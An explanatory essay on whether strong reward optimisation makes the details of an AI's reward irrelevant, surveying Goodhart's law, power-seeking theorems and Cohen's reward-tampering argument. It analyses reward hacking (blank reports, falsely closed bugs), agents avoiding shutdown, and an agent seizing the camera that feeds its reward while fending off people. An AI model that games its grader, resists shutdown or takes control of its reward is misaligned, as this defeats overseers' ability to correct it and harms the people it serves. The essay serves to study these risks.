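# Whether strong optimisation of reward makes the details of the reward irrelevant

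## What does it mean to say that the details of reward stop mattering?

Reinforcement learning trains AI systems by scoring what they do. The system acts, a grader (a program, a person or another AI model) returns a numerical score called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the system to make higher-scoring actions more likely. Researchers became known for applying the method to video games, and developers now use it to turn language models, which initially only continue text, into assistants and coding agents.

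Reward steers training, so systems rewarded for different things should turn out differently. Some researchers argue that this holds only for weak systems. Their irrelevance claim is that a system good enough at obtaining reward will behave the same way whatever the details of its rewards and training tasks, because it will gather power, take control of the score, or push any imperfect measure to a bad extreme. Critics answer that the goals a system learns, and what happens under heavy optimisation, still depend on those details. The dispute is hard to judge as it stands because the irrelevance claim has at least five versions, and some could be true while others are false.

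### How training by reward works

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) starts with a thermostat that has to keep a room at 70°F. At each step, the thermostat reads the temperature, turns the heater on or off, and gets a reward of 1 if the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 if not. The reward function is the rule that assigns these numbers, and the policy is the rule the thermostat uses to choose "on" or "off". At first the policy is random and the temperature swings wildly, but over many rounds of trial and error the policy becomes sensible, such as "on below 70°F, off otherwise".

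An episode is a stretch of actions that share a score. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected total over the episode, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the first reward, r₁ the next, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. With γ at 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one. The training distribution is the range of situations the system encounters in training and how often each occurs. For the thermostat, it might include a mild autumn but no winter.

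With a language model, the situation is usually a prompt and the action is the whole reply, so an episode is one prompt and one reply. Agents that use tools over many steps have longer episodes, often with a single reward at the end. Because no formula separates good replies from bad ones, developers collect human judgements about which of two replies is better and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes two other common graders: an AI judge that replaces the people, and automatic checks such as unit tests for code.

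All of these are stand-ins for what the developers want. Wang and colleagues write r* for the true reward, which nobody can observe directly, and r̃ for the proxy reward that training actually optimises. They call the difference r* − r̃ the proxy gap. A unit test has a proxy gap because it checks only the final answer, not how the model reached it, and a reward model has one because it reduces many people's preferences, which vary with context, to a single number.

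The resulting problem is usually called Goodhart's law. The British economist Charles Goodhart remarked in 1975, about monetary policy, that statistical regularities tend to break down once somebody uses them for control. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. In reinforcement learning, this typically appears as over-optimisation, where the true reward rises along with the proxy for a while, then falls while the proxy keeps climbing. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, in which a model does well on the examples it trained on and badly on fresh examples of the same task. An over-optimised model earns more proxy reward even on fresh examples, but the proxy is the wrong target. It may produce long, confident replies that help nobody, or strings of rare words that the reward model happens to score highly. Both are examples of reward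 hacking, which means getting high reward in a way the designers did not intend. Reward tampering, or wireheading, goes further and interferes with the process that computes or delivers the reward.

Researchers mostly measure how far optimisation has gone by the KL divergence between the new policy and the starting one. This is the sum, over all possible replies x, of P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)), where P(x) is the new policy's probability of giving x and Q(x) is the starting policy's. Suppose a model gives each of two replies half the time. If training shifts the split to 90% and 10%, the divergence is about 0.37 (with natural logarithms), and if the model comes to give the same reply every time, it is 0.69. If training makes a model always give a reply that it originally gave one time in a million, the divergence is 13.8. Developers commonly subtract a multiple β of this divergence from the reward,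 so a smaller β lets the model move further from its starting point to increase reward.

"Strong optimisation" in the irrelevance claim can mean either of two different things, a large divergence of this kind or a capable agent. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) represents a very capable agent as the policy that maximises the proxy reward with knowledge of how actions lead to outcomes. This definition does not depend on how far the policy has diverged from its starting point.

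### Two things called a reward distribution

People on both sides say that "the reward distribution" does or does not matter, and they use the phrase for two unrelated things.

The details of reward can mean how rewards, and the errors in them, are spread over outcomes. Two graders might each score the same thousand replies. The first gives every reply one point too many. The second is right about 999 of them and gives a thousand points too many to one worthless reply. Each errs by one point on average. But the first grader's errors don't change the ranking, so a model that searches for the highest score still finds the best reply, while under the second grader it finds the worthless one. A weak optimiser that tried only a handful of replies would probably miss the worthless one and so choose the same reply under either grader.

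The phrase can also mean the training distribution, which is the mix of tasks on which the rewards are earned. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) retells the standard example, in which an agent was rewarded for collecting a coin in a video game. The coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right. The reward was correct, since the agent earned it only for collecting the coin. But getting the coin and going right always coincided in these levels, so the agent could not learn the difference from the reward. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) similarly distinguishes goal misspecification, where the reward is wrong, from goal misgeneralisation, where the system learns the wrong goal from the reward.

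Mathematical work adds a third usage, which is best set aside here. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) uses "reward function distribution" to mean a probability distribution over possible reward functions, which represents an observer's uncertainty about which one an agent will optimise. It does not describe the errors in a given reward or the tasks in a given training run.

### Getting reward and wanting it

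The coin-runner got plenty of reward, but that doesn't show it was pursuing reward, or even coins. Much of the argument about whether the details of reward matter depends on the difference between getting reward and pursuing it.

In the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner defines a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably prefers reward without the completed task to the completed task without reward. Turner's example is preferring the reward of eating pizza without the pizza to the pizza without the reward. This test depends only on the agent's choices, so an agent can pass it without an explicit internal concept of reward. The test also requires a situation where the agent can get either the reward or the completed task but not both, and in ordinary training the two mostly occur together. High training scores therefore don't show which of the two the agent prefers.

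Højmark and colleagues use a narrower notion for language models, in which a reward-seeker represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. It may value approval for its own sake or as a way to protect some other aim. A model can hack its reward without being a reward-seeker, for example if it has learned to mark difficult tests "skip" without ever reasoning about how it is scored. A reward-seeker, in turn, may never hack, because it thinks the grader rewards good behaviour. *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, treats reward-seekers as one kind of fitness-seeker, a broader class of models that aim to be reinforced or selected. Another kind wants to be deployed and would give up reward for it.

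Many goals can fit the same training record. Krakovna and Kramar, in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), define the training-compatible goal set as all the reward functions for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal, and assume for simplicity that training picks one of them at random. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) calls this assumption Equiprobable Training-Consistent Reward. It grants much of what is in dispute, because if every compatible goal is equally likely, the order of the tasks, their frequencies and the ease of learning one goal rather than another matter only insofar as they change which goals are compatible. The assumption cannot settle whether real training makes systems want reward, which is an empirical question.

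### Five versions of the claim

The mildest version is that different rewards produce the same abilities. On this view, a system trained hard enough on almost any demanding work ends up able to plan, write code and predict people. The work has to be demanding because no amount of optimisation will get more out of the thermostat's reward than well-timed switching. Two systems trained with equal effort on different but comparably rich tasks would be evidence against this version if their skills outside those tasks drifted further apart as training went on. Lambert mentions an open model, Tülu 3, whose developers ran reinforcement learning on mathematics prompts alone and found that it kept its abilities across a broad range of tasks. But the model already had most of those abilities, so this is weak evidence about what a reward creates.

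In a second version of the claim, different rewards lead to the same means. This is instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with different final goals to favour things like resources and survival. It cannot hold for every goal. One of the reward functions in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* gives a reward of 1 in a single chosen state and 0 everywhere else. If that state is "switched off", the best policy is to get switched off. So the version worth testing is about most rewards, or about the ones that training is likely to instil. It would be doubtful if ordinary training goals commonly left a capable system with nothing to gain from more resources or from staying switched on.

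The details of reward could also stop mattering because a strong enough system would seize whatever computes its score, regardless of what the score was for. The purest case is AIXI, a mathematical idealisation of an agent that maximises reward. Turner accepts that AIXI would end up wireheading (taking over its own reward) under any reward except something like a constant one, but denies that this has any practical bearing on the systems people train. Evidence against the claim that strong systems seize their reward would be a system that understands it could do so, has a good chance of succeeding, and does the work anyway.

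Other people mean only that the results are equally bad. The systems may do quite different things, as long as each ends in disaster. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* gives the example of a coding agent that maintains and operates a company's software. Its reward might come from human ratings, a written constitution, or a combination of such sources. On this view, once the agent is capable enough, the choice of source makes no difference to how bad the outcome is. The claim would be false if optimising even one imperfect reward to the limit had a tolerable outcome, or if one such reward led to a nuisance and another to a catastrophe.

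The last version is that training of any kind produces the same motivation. Ajeya Cotra, in an appendix on the blog Cold Takes, comes close to this view. Cotra expects a powerful model to "play the training game", which means doing whatever scores best, including exploiting the graders' biases and ignorance. Cotra argues that anyone who expects otherwise is claiming to understand a particular way in which gradient descent, the algorithm that adjusts the model, consistently falls short of the optimum. This is a fair challenge about conduct, but it gives less support to the claim about motivation, because different motives can produce the same conduct. Redwood Research lists three kinds of motive that would all do about equally well in training: fitness-seeking, scheming (earning reward now to gain influence for some later end), and a patchwork of narrower drives. If systems trained on different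 tasks all earned top marks but chose differently in Turner's kind of test, that would count against sameness of motivation.

### Reports and bugs

The details of reward can matter, stop mattering and then matter again, as a small example shows. A company trains two agents to maintain its software, one with reward A, given for each report filed, and the other with reward B, given for each bug fixed. If both agents want reward, each takes whichever course has the highest expected reward in the episode. Honest work earns 10 under either scheme. But A's grader also counts blank reports, and B's counts any bug marked as closed, whether or not it was fixed. Exploiting these flaws earns 50 under A and 40 under B. Either agent can instead try to seize the machine that keeps the score, which yields 1,000 with probability p and otherwise nothing.

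| Course of action | Expected reward under A | Expected reward under B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Honest work | 10 | 10 |
| Exploit the grader's fault | 50 | 40 |
| Seize the score, p = 0.01 | 10 | 10 |
| Seize the score, p = 0.5 | 500 | 500 |
| Seize the score, but the episode ends first | 0 | 0 |

At p = 0.01 an attempt on the score is worth no more than honest work, and neither agent makes one. Instead, agent A files blank reports and agent B closes bugs it has not fixed. The company gets a cluttered archive from A and broken software from B, so even the damage depends on the reward. At p = 0.5 the attempt is worth 500 and both agents make it, so an observer could no longer tell from their behaviour which agent was paid for what. Agent A switches at p = 0.05 and agent B at p = 0.04. Between those values, B makes the attempt while A still files blank reports.

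The irrelevance claim is most plausible here. Greater capability raises p, and when the prize dwarfs everything else, the gap between 50 and 40 hardly matters. But the size of the prize is also a detail of the reward. If the score cannot go above 60, a seizure at p = 0.5 is worth only 30, and the agents return to their separate frauds. Unfortunately, repairing the graders' faults lowers the p at which seizure becomes worthwhile. If the prize is again 1,000 and the only alternative is honest work, seizure has the higher expected reward at any p above 0.01.

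Now suppose the prize is still 1,000 and p is still 0.5, but seizing the score takes three days and the episode lasts only one. The attempt then earns nothing within the episode, so the agents go back to exploiting their different faults, though neither has become less capable. Redwood Research applies the same reasoning to real systems. An AI rewarded after building a single training environment is unlikely to have time to disempower anyone first, but one that thinks of its whole deployment as a single long episode might. Agents might also collude across episodes. The calculation depends on where the agent thinks its episode ends, which its training helps to shape.

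## Do perfect optimisers with different rewards behave alike?

A perfect optimiser is an agent that always follows a policy with the highest expected total reward. No trained system reaches this ideal, but it helps test whether the details of the reward matter. If two perfect optimisers behave differently in the same environment, the cause must be their rewards rather than a lack of skill, unless they have merely chosen different policies that are equally good. Without knowing the environment, one can count on identical behaviour only if any differences between the rewards are of a few special kinds. But agents with quite different rewards often make the same early moves, and several theorems explain why.

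### Changes to the reward that make no difference

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number does not change which policies are optimal. A thermostat that earns 10 for a comfortable room should switch the heater on and off at the same moments as one that earns 1. Adding a constant to the reward at every step also makes no difference, provided that every policy runs for the same number of steps. If the agent can end the episode early, an extra point per step gives it a reason to prolong the episode.

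Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a much larger family of harmless changes. They were studying reward shaping, in which developers add extra rewards as hints to speed up learning. A robot that earns reward only for reaching a distant door may never stumble on it, so its developers might also reward it for getting closer. The best policy stays the best if the extra reward for moving from state s to state s′ has the form

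F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor and Φ, the potential, is any function that gives each state a number.

Suppose the potential is 0 in the corridor and 10 beside the door, and γ is 0.9. Stepping up to the door earns a reward of 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9, and stepping back earns 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10. The second reward comes one step later, so it is discounted to −9, and the round trip adds up to zero. If the developers had instead given a reward of 9 for each approach and no penalty for each retreat, the robot could have earned more by pacing back and forth than by going through the door. Ng and colleagues traced some well-known "bugs" in shaping to extra rewards that lack the potential-based form.

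The same cancellation happens along any path. Each state's potential enters the discounted sum once with a plus sign, when the agent arrives, and once with a minus sign, when it leaves. Only −Φ(s₀) remains, where s₀ is the starting state. For tasks that end, the term left over at the last state must not depend on the agent's actions, as *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. The usual way to ensure this is to set the final potential to zero. Every policy then loses the same amount. So shaping preserves the whole ranking of policies, not only which one is best, as *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out.

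Shaping is a minor case of a detail that matters to weak systems but not to strong ones. The hints may decide whether a weak learner ever finds the door, whereas a perfect optimiser would go there without them. This is because potential-based hints leave the task unchanged, so we can't infer anything from them about agents with different tasks.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. If the extra reward does not have the potential-based form, it may make a policy optimal that does badly by the original reward. Whether it does depends on the environment. For example, raising the reward of a state that no policy can reach changes nothing. But a developer who doesn't know the environment in detail cannot rely on the extra reward being harmless.

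When outcomes are uncertain, behaviour depends on the sizes of the rewards as well as their order, so even a change that preserves the order can alter behaviour. The agent from the earlier example can earn 50 by filing blank reports or try to seize the score, which pays 1,000 if it works. With a 10% chance of success, the attempt is worth 100 on average, so the agent makes it. If every reward is replaced by its square root, the agent still prefers 1,000 to 50, but the blank reports are now worth about 7.1 and the attempt only about 3.2, so it files the reports.

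### The same abilities from different rewards

In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and two colleagues at the AI company DeepMind (2021) conjecture that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. This resembles the mildest version of the irrelevance claim, the one about abilities. In the section "Which reward signal?", they imagine an agent that gets +1 each time it collects a round pebble. To collect many, it may need to recognise pebbles, find its way to beaches, and understand how waves and tides move pebbles. It may end up persuading people to help, quarrying and shaping new pebbles, or building a corporation that collects them. They argue that because the natural world is so complex, even an innocuous reward may require general intelligence.

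On this account, the environment largely determines which abilities an agent develops. Silver and colleagues cite AlphaZero, a program that learned Go from a reward of +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and nothing before the end. The same algorithm, rewarded for winning at chess, learned different skills, such as king safety and piece mobility. Silver and colleagues accept that different rewards in different environments may produce distinct forms of intelligence whose abilities cannot be compared. They also don't guarantee how much experience an agent would need, and they grant that learning fails in some constructed environments. Go and chess are far narrower than the world of the pebble collector, so the conjecture goes well beyond its evidence.

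Even if it is right, agents with the same abilities can behave differently. Another of their examples is a kitchen robot rewarded for cleanliness, which might learn to persuade young children to make less mess. The pebble collector might also learn to persuade people, but it would use that ability to get them to bring pebbles.

Glukhov, a researcher at JPMorgan Chase, objects in *Reward is not enough* (2022) that the kitchen robot could also maximise cleanliness by destroying every source of mess, including the utensils, the pets, the children and their parents. Glukhov argues that designers have to prevent this by supplying constraints from outside, since a robot can hardly learn by trial and error that it must not kill, and that a robot needs more constraints the more it can do. This is a weak objection to the claim about abilities, because a robot that wipes out a household also needs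 perception and planning. It is a much better objection to the idea that the reward's details stop mattering, because two equally able robots would treat the family very differently if only one had a rule against harming people.

Glukhov adds that real tasks nearly always have several conflicting objectives. Peter Vamplew and colleagues built their reply, *Scalar reward is not enough* (2022), around this point. They argue that a single number cannot account for some aspects of intelligence, that agents should track several objectives separately, and that a single-number reward is too risky for building a general AI that respects human values. Neither reply shows that a pebble reward would fail to produce a capable agent, but both give reasons to care what else is in the reward.

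### Why different rewards favour the same first move

The best-known mathematical case for instrumental convergence begins by counting the ways to assign utilities (numbers for how much an agent values each outcome). *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) uses the video game Pac-Man, in which the player moves through a maze and avoids ghosts. Suppose that going left leads to a ghost and death, while going right leads to a choice between a cherry and an apple. If we ignore the game's usual score, there are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to the three outcomes.

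| Utility of death | Utility of cherry | Utility of apple | Best first move | Final outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Left | Death |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Left | Death |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Right | Cherry |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Right | Cherry |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Right | Apple |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Right | Apple |

Going right is best in four of the six cases because two of the three outcomes are on the right. But the four agents that go right then split up, with two heading for the cherry and two for the apple.

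Adding more outcomes on the right makes the agents' first moves more alike but their final outcomes less alike. If 99 outcomes lie to the right and one to the left, going right is best for 99% of the orderings. If two agents get their orderings independently and at random, the chance that they rank the same outcome first is 1%.

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, by Turner and four colleagues, turns this kind of count into theorems about Markov decision processes, which are models with a set of states and a set of actions that move the agent between states with known probabilities. The paper keeps the environment fixed and varies the reward.

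Suppose the part of the environment to the right contains a copy of the part to the left, so that every possible future on the left has a matching future on the right with different states in it. If a reward function makes going left strictly better, then swapping the reward of each state on the left with that of its counterpart on the right makes going right strictly better, because the rewards that made left attractive are now available on the right. This swap gives each reward function that favours left its own partner that favours right. So, among all the ways of shuffling a given set of rewards over the states, at least as many favour right as favour left, which is what "most reward functions" means in these theorems.

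This result holds for every discount factor, but few environments contain the kind of exact copy it requires. A second theorem, about agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future, has weaker requirements and compares only where the agent could end up. Such models usually represent shutdown as one state that the agent can never leave, whereas an agent that stays on can typically end up in many other states. So for most reward functions, the best policy avoids shutdown. In the full game of Pac-Man, dying immediately leads to a single "game over" screen, while staying alive leaves thousands of final configurations reachable. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though most of them are very different from the game's actual score.

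The theorem applies only to where an agent ends up. A robot may well cross the middle of a room, even though most reward functions give it no reason to stay there for ever.

To connect these results with power, Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the average, over many possible reward functions, of the best future the agent could secure from there:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)].

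Here V*(s) is the highest expected total reward from state s, R(s) is the reward for being in s, and E is the average over reward functions. The factor in front keeps power from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, permanent shutdown has power 1/2, the average of a single draw. A state from which the agent can move to either of two states and stay there has power 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws.

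The best policy need not seek power, as a counterexample in an appendix to the same work shows. One move keeps three destinations reachable, and another is a shortcut to only two of them. The first move leads to more power (3/4 against 2/3), but the shortcut is better for two thirds of reward functions, because the longer route is worth taking only if the third destination is the best.

### Convergence depends on the reward having an effect

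Trained systems are almost never perfect optimisers, so a theorem that covered only perfect ones would have limited use. Turner and Tadepalli instead require a property they call retargetability. Let θ be the setting that steers the agent's decisions, such as its utilities or the reward used in training, and let A and B be two sets of outcomes. A decision procedure is retargetable from A to B if one fixed way of shuffling θ turns every setting that makes the agent more likely to choose from A than from B into a setting that makes it more likely to choose from B. If n different shuffles do this and never produce the same setting twice, then at least n times as many settings favour B as favour A. In the three-outcome case n is 2, which gives the split of four to two.

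Perfect optimisers with goals over outcomes pass this test, and so do many imperfect ones. An agent that always goes left to the ghost, whatever its utilities, fails it. An agent that picks one of the three outcomes at random passes trivially, because it is more likely to pick from the larger set under every setting. Apart from such trivial cases, the theorem relies on behaviour changing with the setting. The argument would fail if swapping the rewards for death and the cherry made no difference to what the agent did. These theorems are therefore not evidence that a strong agent ignores the details of its reward.

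Turner and Tadepalli also suggest that better learning algorithms are more retargetable. Their example is Montezuma's Revenge, an adventure game in which reward is rare and the player has to get past deadly traps. DQN, an early deep-learning algorithm, explores too poorly to leave the first room, whichever items it is rewarded for. A better explorer can learn to stay near the key in the first room or to fetch a sword from another room, depending on which earns more reward. If this pattern holds generally, greater capability makes the final outcome *more* sensitive to the reward, but it also makes some intermediate steps, such as leaving the first room, more common.

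An agent that explores well will still learn to stay put if it is rewarded only at its starting position. Turner has argued that training an agent on a reward need not make that reward its goal.

### How strong is the pull of power?

"Most reward functions" could mean 51% or 99.9% of them, which would support quite different predictions. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) distinguishes three degrees of convergence. It models an agent that makes a series of choices in a decision tree, where chance also affects the final outcome. The agent maximises expected utility, and its utilities come from a random process that need only favour no outcome over any other, rule out no assignment of utilities, and almost never make the agent indifferent to everything. Something is a weakly convergent goal if such an agent is at least as likely to choose it as not, strictly convergent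 if the agent is more likely to choose it than not, and absolutely convergent if the agent is certain to.

Whether power qualifies depends on what counts as having more of it. Tarsney defines an agent's power in terms of the lotteries it can bring about, where a lottery assigns a probability to each possible outcome.

| What makes position X more powerful than position Y | How strongly random agents favour X |
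| --- | --- |
| X offers every lottery that Y offers, and more | More likely than not (strict) |
| X improves on Y in every direction | Certain (absolute) |
| X offers a relabelled copy of Y's lotteries, and more | At least as likely (weak) |
| X improves in every direction on a relabelled copy of Y | More likely than not (strict) |

Improving "in every direction" means that, whichever of Y's lotteries the agent starts from, X lets it shift at least a little probability from any outcome to any other. Extra money or computing power might come close to this. An agent will accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to gain this sort of power. Survival usually meets the condition in the first row, because a surviving agent can do nothing and get roughly the same outcome as if it had been destroyed.

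Real choices seldom fit any row of the table, since taking one path normally closes off others. Tarsney proves that no ranking of positions by power can cover every case and still predict what random agents will choose. The proof compares two positions, each with four possible outcomes. In the first, the agent can rule out one outcome, which leaves the other three with a chance of 1/3 each. In the second, it can raise the chance of one outcome to 1/2, which leaves the others at 1/6 each. An agent that is easy to please, with a utility of 1 for three outcomes and 0 for the fourth, prefers the first position because its expected utility is 1 there and 5/6 in the second. An agent that is hard to please, with a utility of 1 for one outcome and 0 for the rest, prefers the second because its expected utility is 1/2 there and 1/3 in the first. Which position a random agent will prefer therefore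 depends on how reward is distributed over outcomes, specifically whether most are good or most are bad, and the irrelevance claim dismisses this detail.

Tarsney thinks convergence predicts more when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Almost every agent in the model would want such power, unless its prospects are already very good or it would have to give up a lot to try. As with the agents rewarded for reports and bugs, the better an agent's current prospects, the likelier success must be for the attempt to be worthwhile. If success is worth 1 and failure 0, an agent that already expects 0.95 should try only if its chance of success is above 95%. Even if agents with different rewards all made the attempt, they would use the power to bring about different outcomes.

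Tarsney expects convergence to be relatively uninformative about what agents will do in a world where many parties hold power and nobody can hope for anything close to all of it. Even the strongest results can't make an agent's choices certain, because the agent might dislike seeking power in itself. Nor do they imply that an agent who gains power takes it from anyone else. For example, if a group of friends is so deferential that any of them could decide the pizza toppings just by asking, they all have absolute power over the pizza.

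### Are the theorems strong enough to support fears about AI?

Many people learned of these theorems as part of an argument that advanced AI could disempower humanity. The philosopher David Thorstad thinks the theorems cannot support that argument. Tarsney was partly answering Thorstad's earlier working paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024). Thorstad makes his case at length in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026).

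Thorstad distinguishes three claims, each much stronger than the last. The first is that power would help agents with many different goals. The second is that many agents would actually pursue power. The third, which the argument for catastrophe requires, is that many agents would pursue it to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. For example, money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank even if escape were certain, because other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law matter too. A perfect optimiser can have such scruples only if they are part of its reward, so whether the example applies to perfect optimisers depends on which rewards they are likely to have.

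One of Thorstad's complaints is that the theorems don't support the catastrophe argument. They show that most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown, but not that the agent would take resources from people or remove people who might switch it off. For example, an agent might want to keep running so that it can save the whales. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that agents would accumulate resources at others' expense. I think Thorstad is right about the catastrophe argument, but avoiding shutdown is already a case of different rewards leading to the same means.

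A more damaging objection replaces the single shutdown state with what Thorstad calls Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting different sheep, that the agent can move among but never leave. The same theorems then imply that most reward functions favour going to Dreamland. If there are nine other places to end up, a single shutdown state comes first in a tenth of all orderings, but if it is split into 90 states, one of them comes first in about 91%. If the theorems predict behaviour, developers could make agents safe by offering them Dreamland. But a sensible agent might see that all the sheep are much the same, in which case counting states is a poor guide to its behaviour.

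The objection also applies to counting in general. Shuffling the values an agent assigns to its options describes another possible agent, but the number of such agents does not show how likely any of them is. For example, Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100, and swapping those values describes someone who would rob her. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of options increases the number of shuffles that favour crime, but it does not make Thorstad any more likely to have become a criminal. Turner and colleagues had acknowledged that their count treats all shuffles equally, while designers usually try to specify a good reward.

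It is an empirical question whether training selects good values as reliably as a decent upbringing does, and Thorstad's evidence on it is weak. Thorstad told GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. GPT-4o said it would not and gave sensible moral reasons. But a model's answer to a hypothetical question shows little about what a more capable agent would do with real opportunities.

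Even if the counting argument fails, cause and effect can still support the case for convergence. An agent usually loses reward by being switched off if its reward depends on the outside world and it can affect that world only while running. This holds for agents rewarded for collecting pebbles, cleaning kitchens or fixing bugs. Dividing shutdown into 90 kinds of dream doesn't change this, because the agent collects no pebbles in any of them. Thorstad points out that developers do not choose rewards at random, but much of what they want from agents is work of this sort, so their choices may favour staying on more than a random draw would.

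How much an agent loses by being switched off still depends on its reward. An agent rewarded once for delivering a parcel has nothing left to gain after the parcel arrives, but one that gets a point for every pebble it collects, without limit, can always gain more by staying on. A large enough penalty for harming people could stop either agent from resisting shutdown by force.

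## Would a strong reward maximiser take control of its own reward?

The power-seeking theorems predict some shared behaviour among agents that still pursue different goals, because power helps an agent whether it is collecting pebbles or fixing bugs. A more direct argument for the irrelevance claim is that a strong enough agent would pursue the reward itself instead of pebbles or bug fixes. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) makes this argument about an idealised agent that learns its goal from what it observes. It argues that even a faultless reward would not prevent the problem, because no observation can rule out that the designers only wanted the reward to be sent.

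### The box and the camera

Suppose a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that accurately measures how good the world is. A camera films the box, a program reads the number from the picture, and the agent receives that number as its reward. The agent has to learn from experience how its actions affect the number. Any real measure of how good the world is would have faults, but the box's number is accurate by assumption, so if the agent goes wrong, a badly chosen measure can't be the reason.

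After a while the agent has a long record of rewards. The reward could equal the number on the box or the number the camera sees, and the two hypotheses fit the record equally well because the numbers have always been the same. Michael Cohen, who worked on the argument as a doctoral student at Oxford, calls the first the distal model and the second the proximal model, because the box is further from the agent's computation than the camera is.

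The two models imply different best actions, though, so the agent has a reason to find out which is right. It can hold a piece of paper with a different number on it between the box and the camera. The reward will match the number on the paper, because the agent's reward comes through the camera, and this result refutes the distal model. From then on, the agent tries to maximise the number the camera records.

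Holding a "1" up to the camera is easy, but people would notice and switch the agent off, so it has to secure the camera permanently. *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, a popular version of the argument in The Conversation, lists asteroids, cosmic rays and "meddling humans" among the threats to the camera. More energy can always reduce these risks slightly, and an agent that used all of it would leave none for people to live on. In the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explains that the agent would not settle for a modest defence because its reward does not penalise energy use. It would use more energy even to raise the probability of full reward for the next million years from 1 − 10⁻⁶ to 1 − 10⁻⁷.

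### Six assumptions

The argument needs six assumptions, and Cohen accepts that most of them can fail.

| Assumption | A case where it could fail |
| --- | --- |
| 1. The agent forms hypotheses about its environment, including the source of its reward, at least as well as a person | A narrow task that requires no new learning |
| 2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information | An agent built to be pessimistic about anything untried |
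| 3. It does not start out with a large bias towards the distal model | A program that only plays chess |
| 4. Testing the two models costs little | An agent that cares only about its next few rewards |
| 5. With a rich enough choice of actions, taking control is probably possible | An agent sealed in a room with its operator |
| 6. A sufficiently advanced agent will probably beat a weaker one if winning is possible | An agent that is not much more capable than people |

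Cohen says it is critical that the agent take the proximal model seriously and that it have some way of gaining enough power to secure its reward. The irrelevance claim depends most on the first condition, which is Assumption 3. An agent that never doubted the distal model would try to raise the number on the box, which it could do only by making the world better.

Whether Assumption 3 holds depends on the agent, its environment and how it receives its reward. For a chess program, "reward comes from winning" is a far simpler idea than "I am on Earth, a computer is simulating a chess game, and reward comes when that computer records a win". A rational agent would not try to test such a remote possibility, and moving chess pieces would give it almost no way to do so. Cohen expects the assumption to hold for agents that do general work in the real world. They have to understand computers and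 cameras for their jobs, so representing the proximal model adds little complexity.

Whether a strong system tries to take control of its reward therefore depends on its training distribution. A system that has only seen chess positions may go on playing chess however strong it gets, while one trained on varied work in the world may start testing the cameras that determine its reward. The argument is therefore defensible only for agents with broad experience, and for them it may matter little whether the work was bookkeeping or gardening.

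### Objections and replies

Designers could try to teach the agent that reward is not simply what the camera sees. During training, they might hold up the paper themselves and press a button to signal that this reward does not count. Cohen replies that the button is also a physical object, so a slightly longer proximal model, "reward is what the camera sees while nobody presses the button", fits the new evidence just as well. Cohen accepts that many such additions might make the proximal model so complicated that the agent would ignore it, and would like people to investigate this.

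Another objection is that a clever agent would find an easier and less harmful trick, such as writing the highest reward straight into its own memory. Cohen replies that the operators would shut the agent down the next day, so an agent that cares about the long run would also have to secure the computer.

Cohen thinks that other advanced AIs used as guards would have the same incentive to take control of their reward, so the strongest agent could offer to secure everyone's reward at once and the guards would have no reason to refuse. This assumes that the guards are also reward maximisers, and they might well refuse if they were not.

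Turner's more fundamental objection, in *Reward is not the optimization target*, is that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and the resulting agent need not aim at reward at all. Cohen replies with the example of an agent that gets 50 attempts at each of a series of unfamiliar video games. To play well, it has to use the score to work out what counts as success in each game. Whatever we call its motive, the agent treats the score as evidence about its goal, and it can interfere with that evidence. Cohen also finds it hard to believe that an agent could get far more reward than any person without trying to.

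This is a good reply for agents that must learn their goals from reward as they go. It is much weaker for an agent that stops receiving reward when training ends, as most language models do. Such an agent can still hold up the paper, but it gets no reward to show which model was right. Cohen expects agents like this to be of limited use in some settings. That is a prediction about what developers will want, and it doesn't show that every strong agent will tamper.

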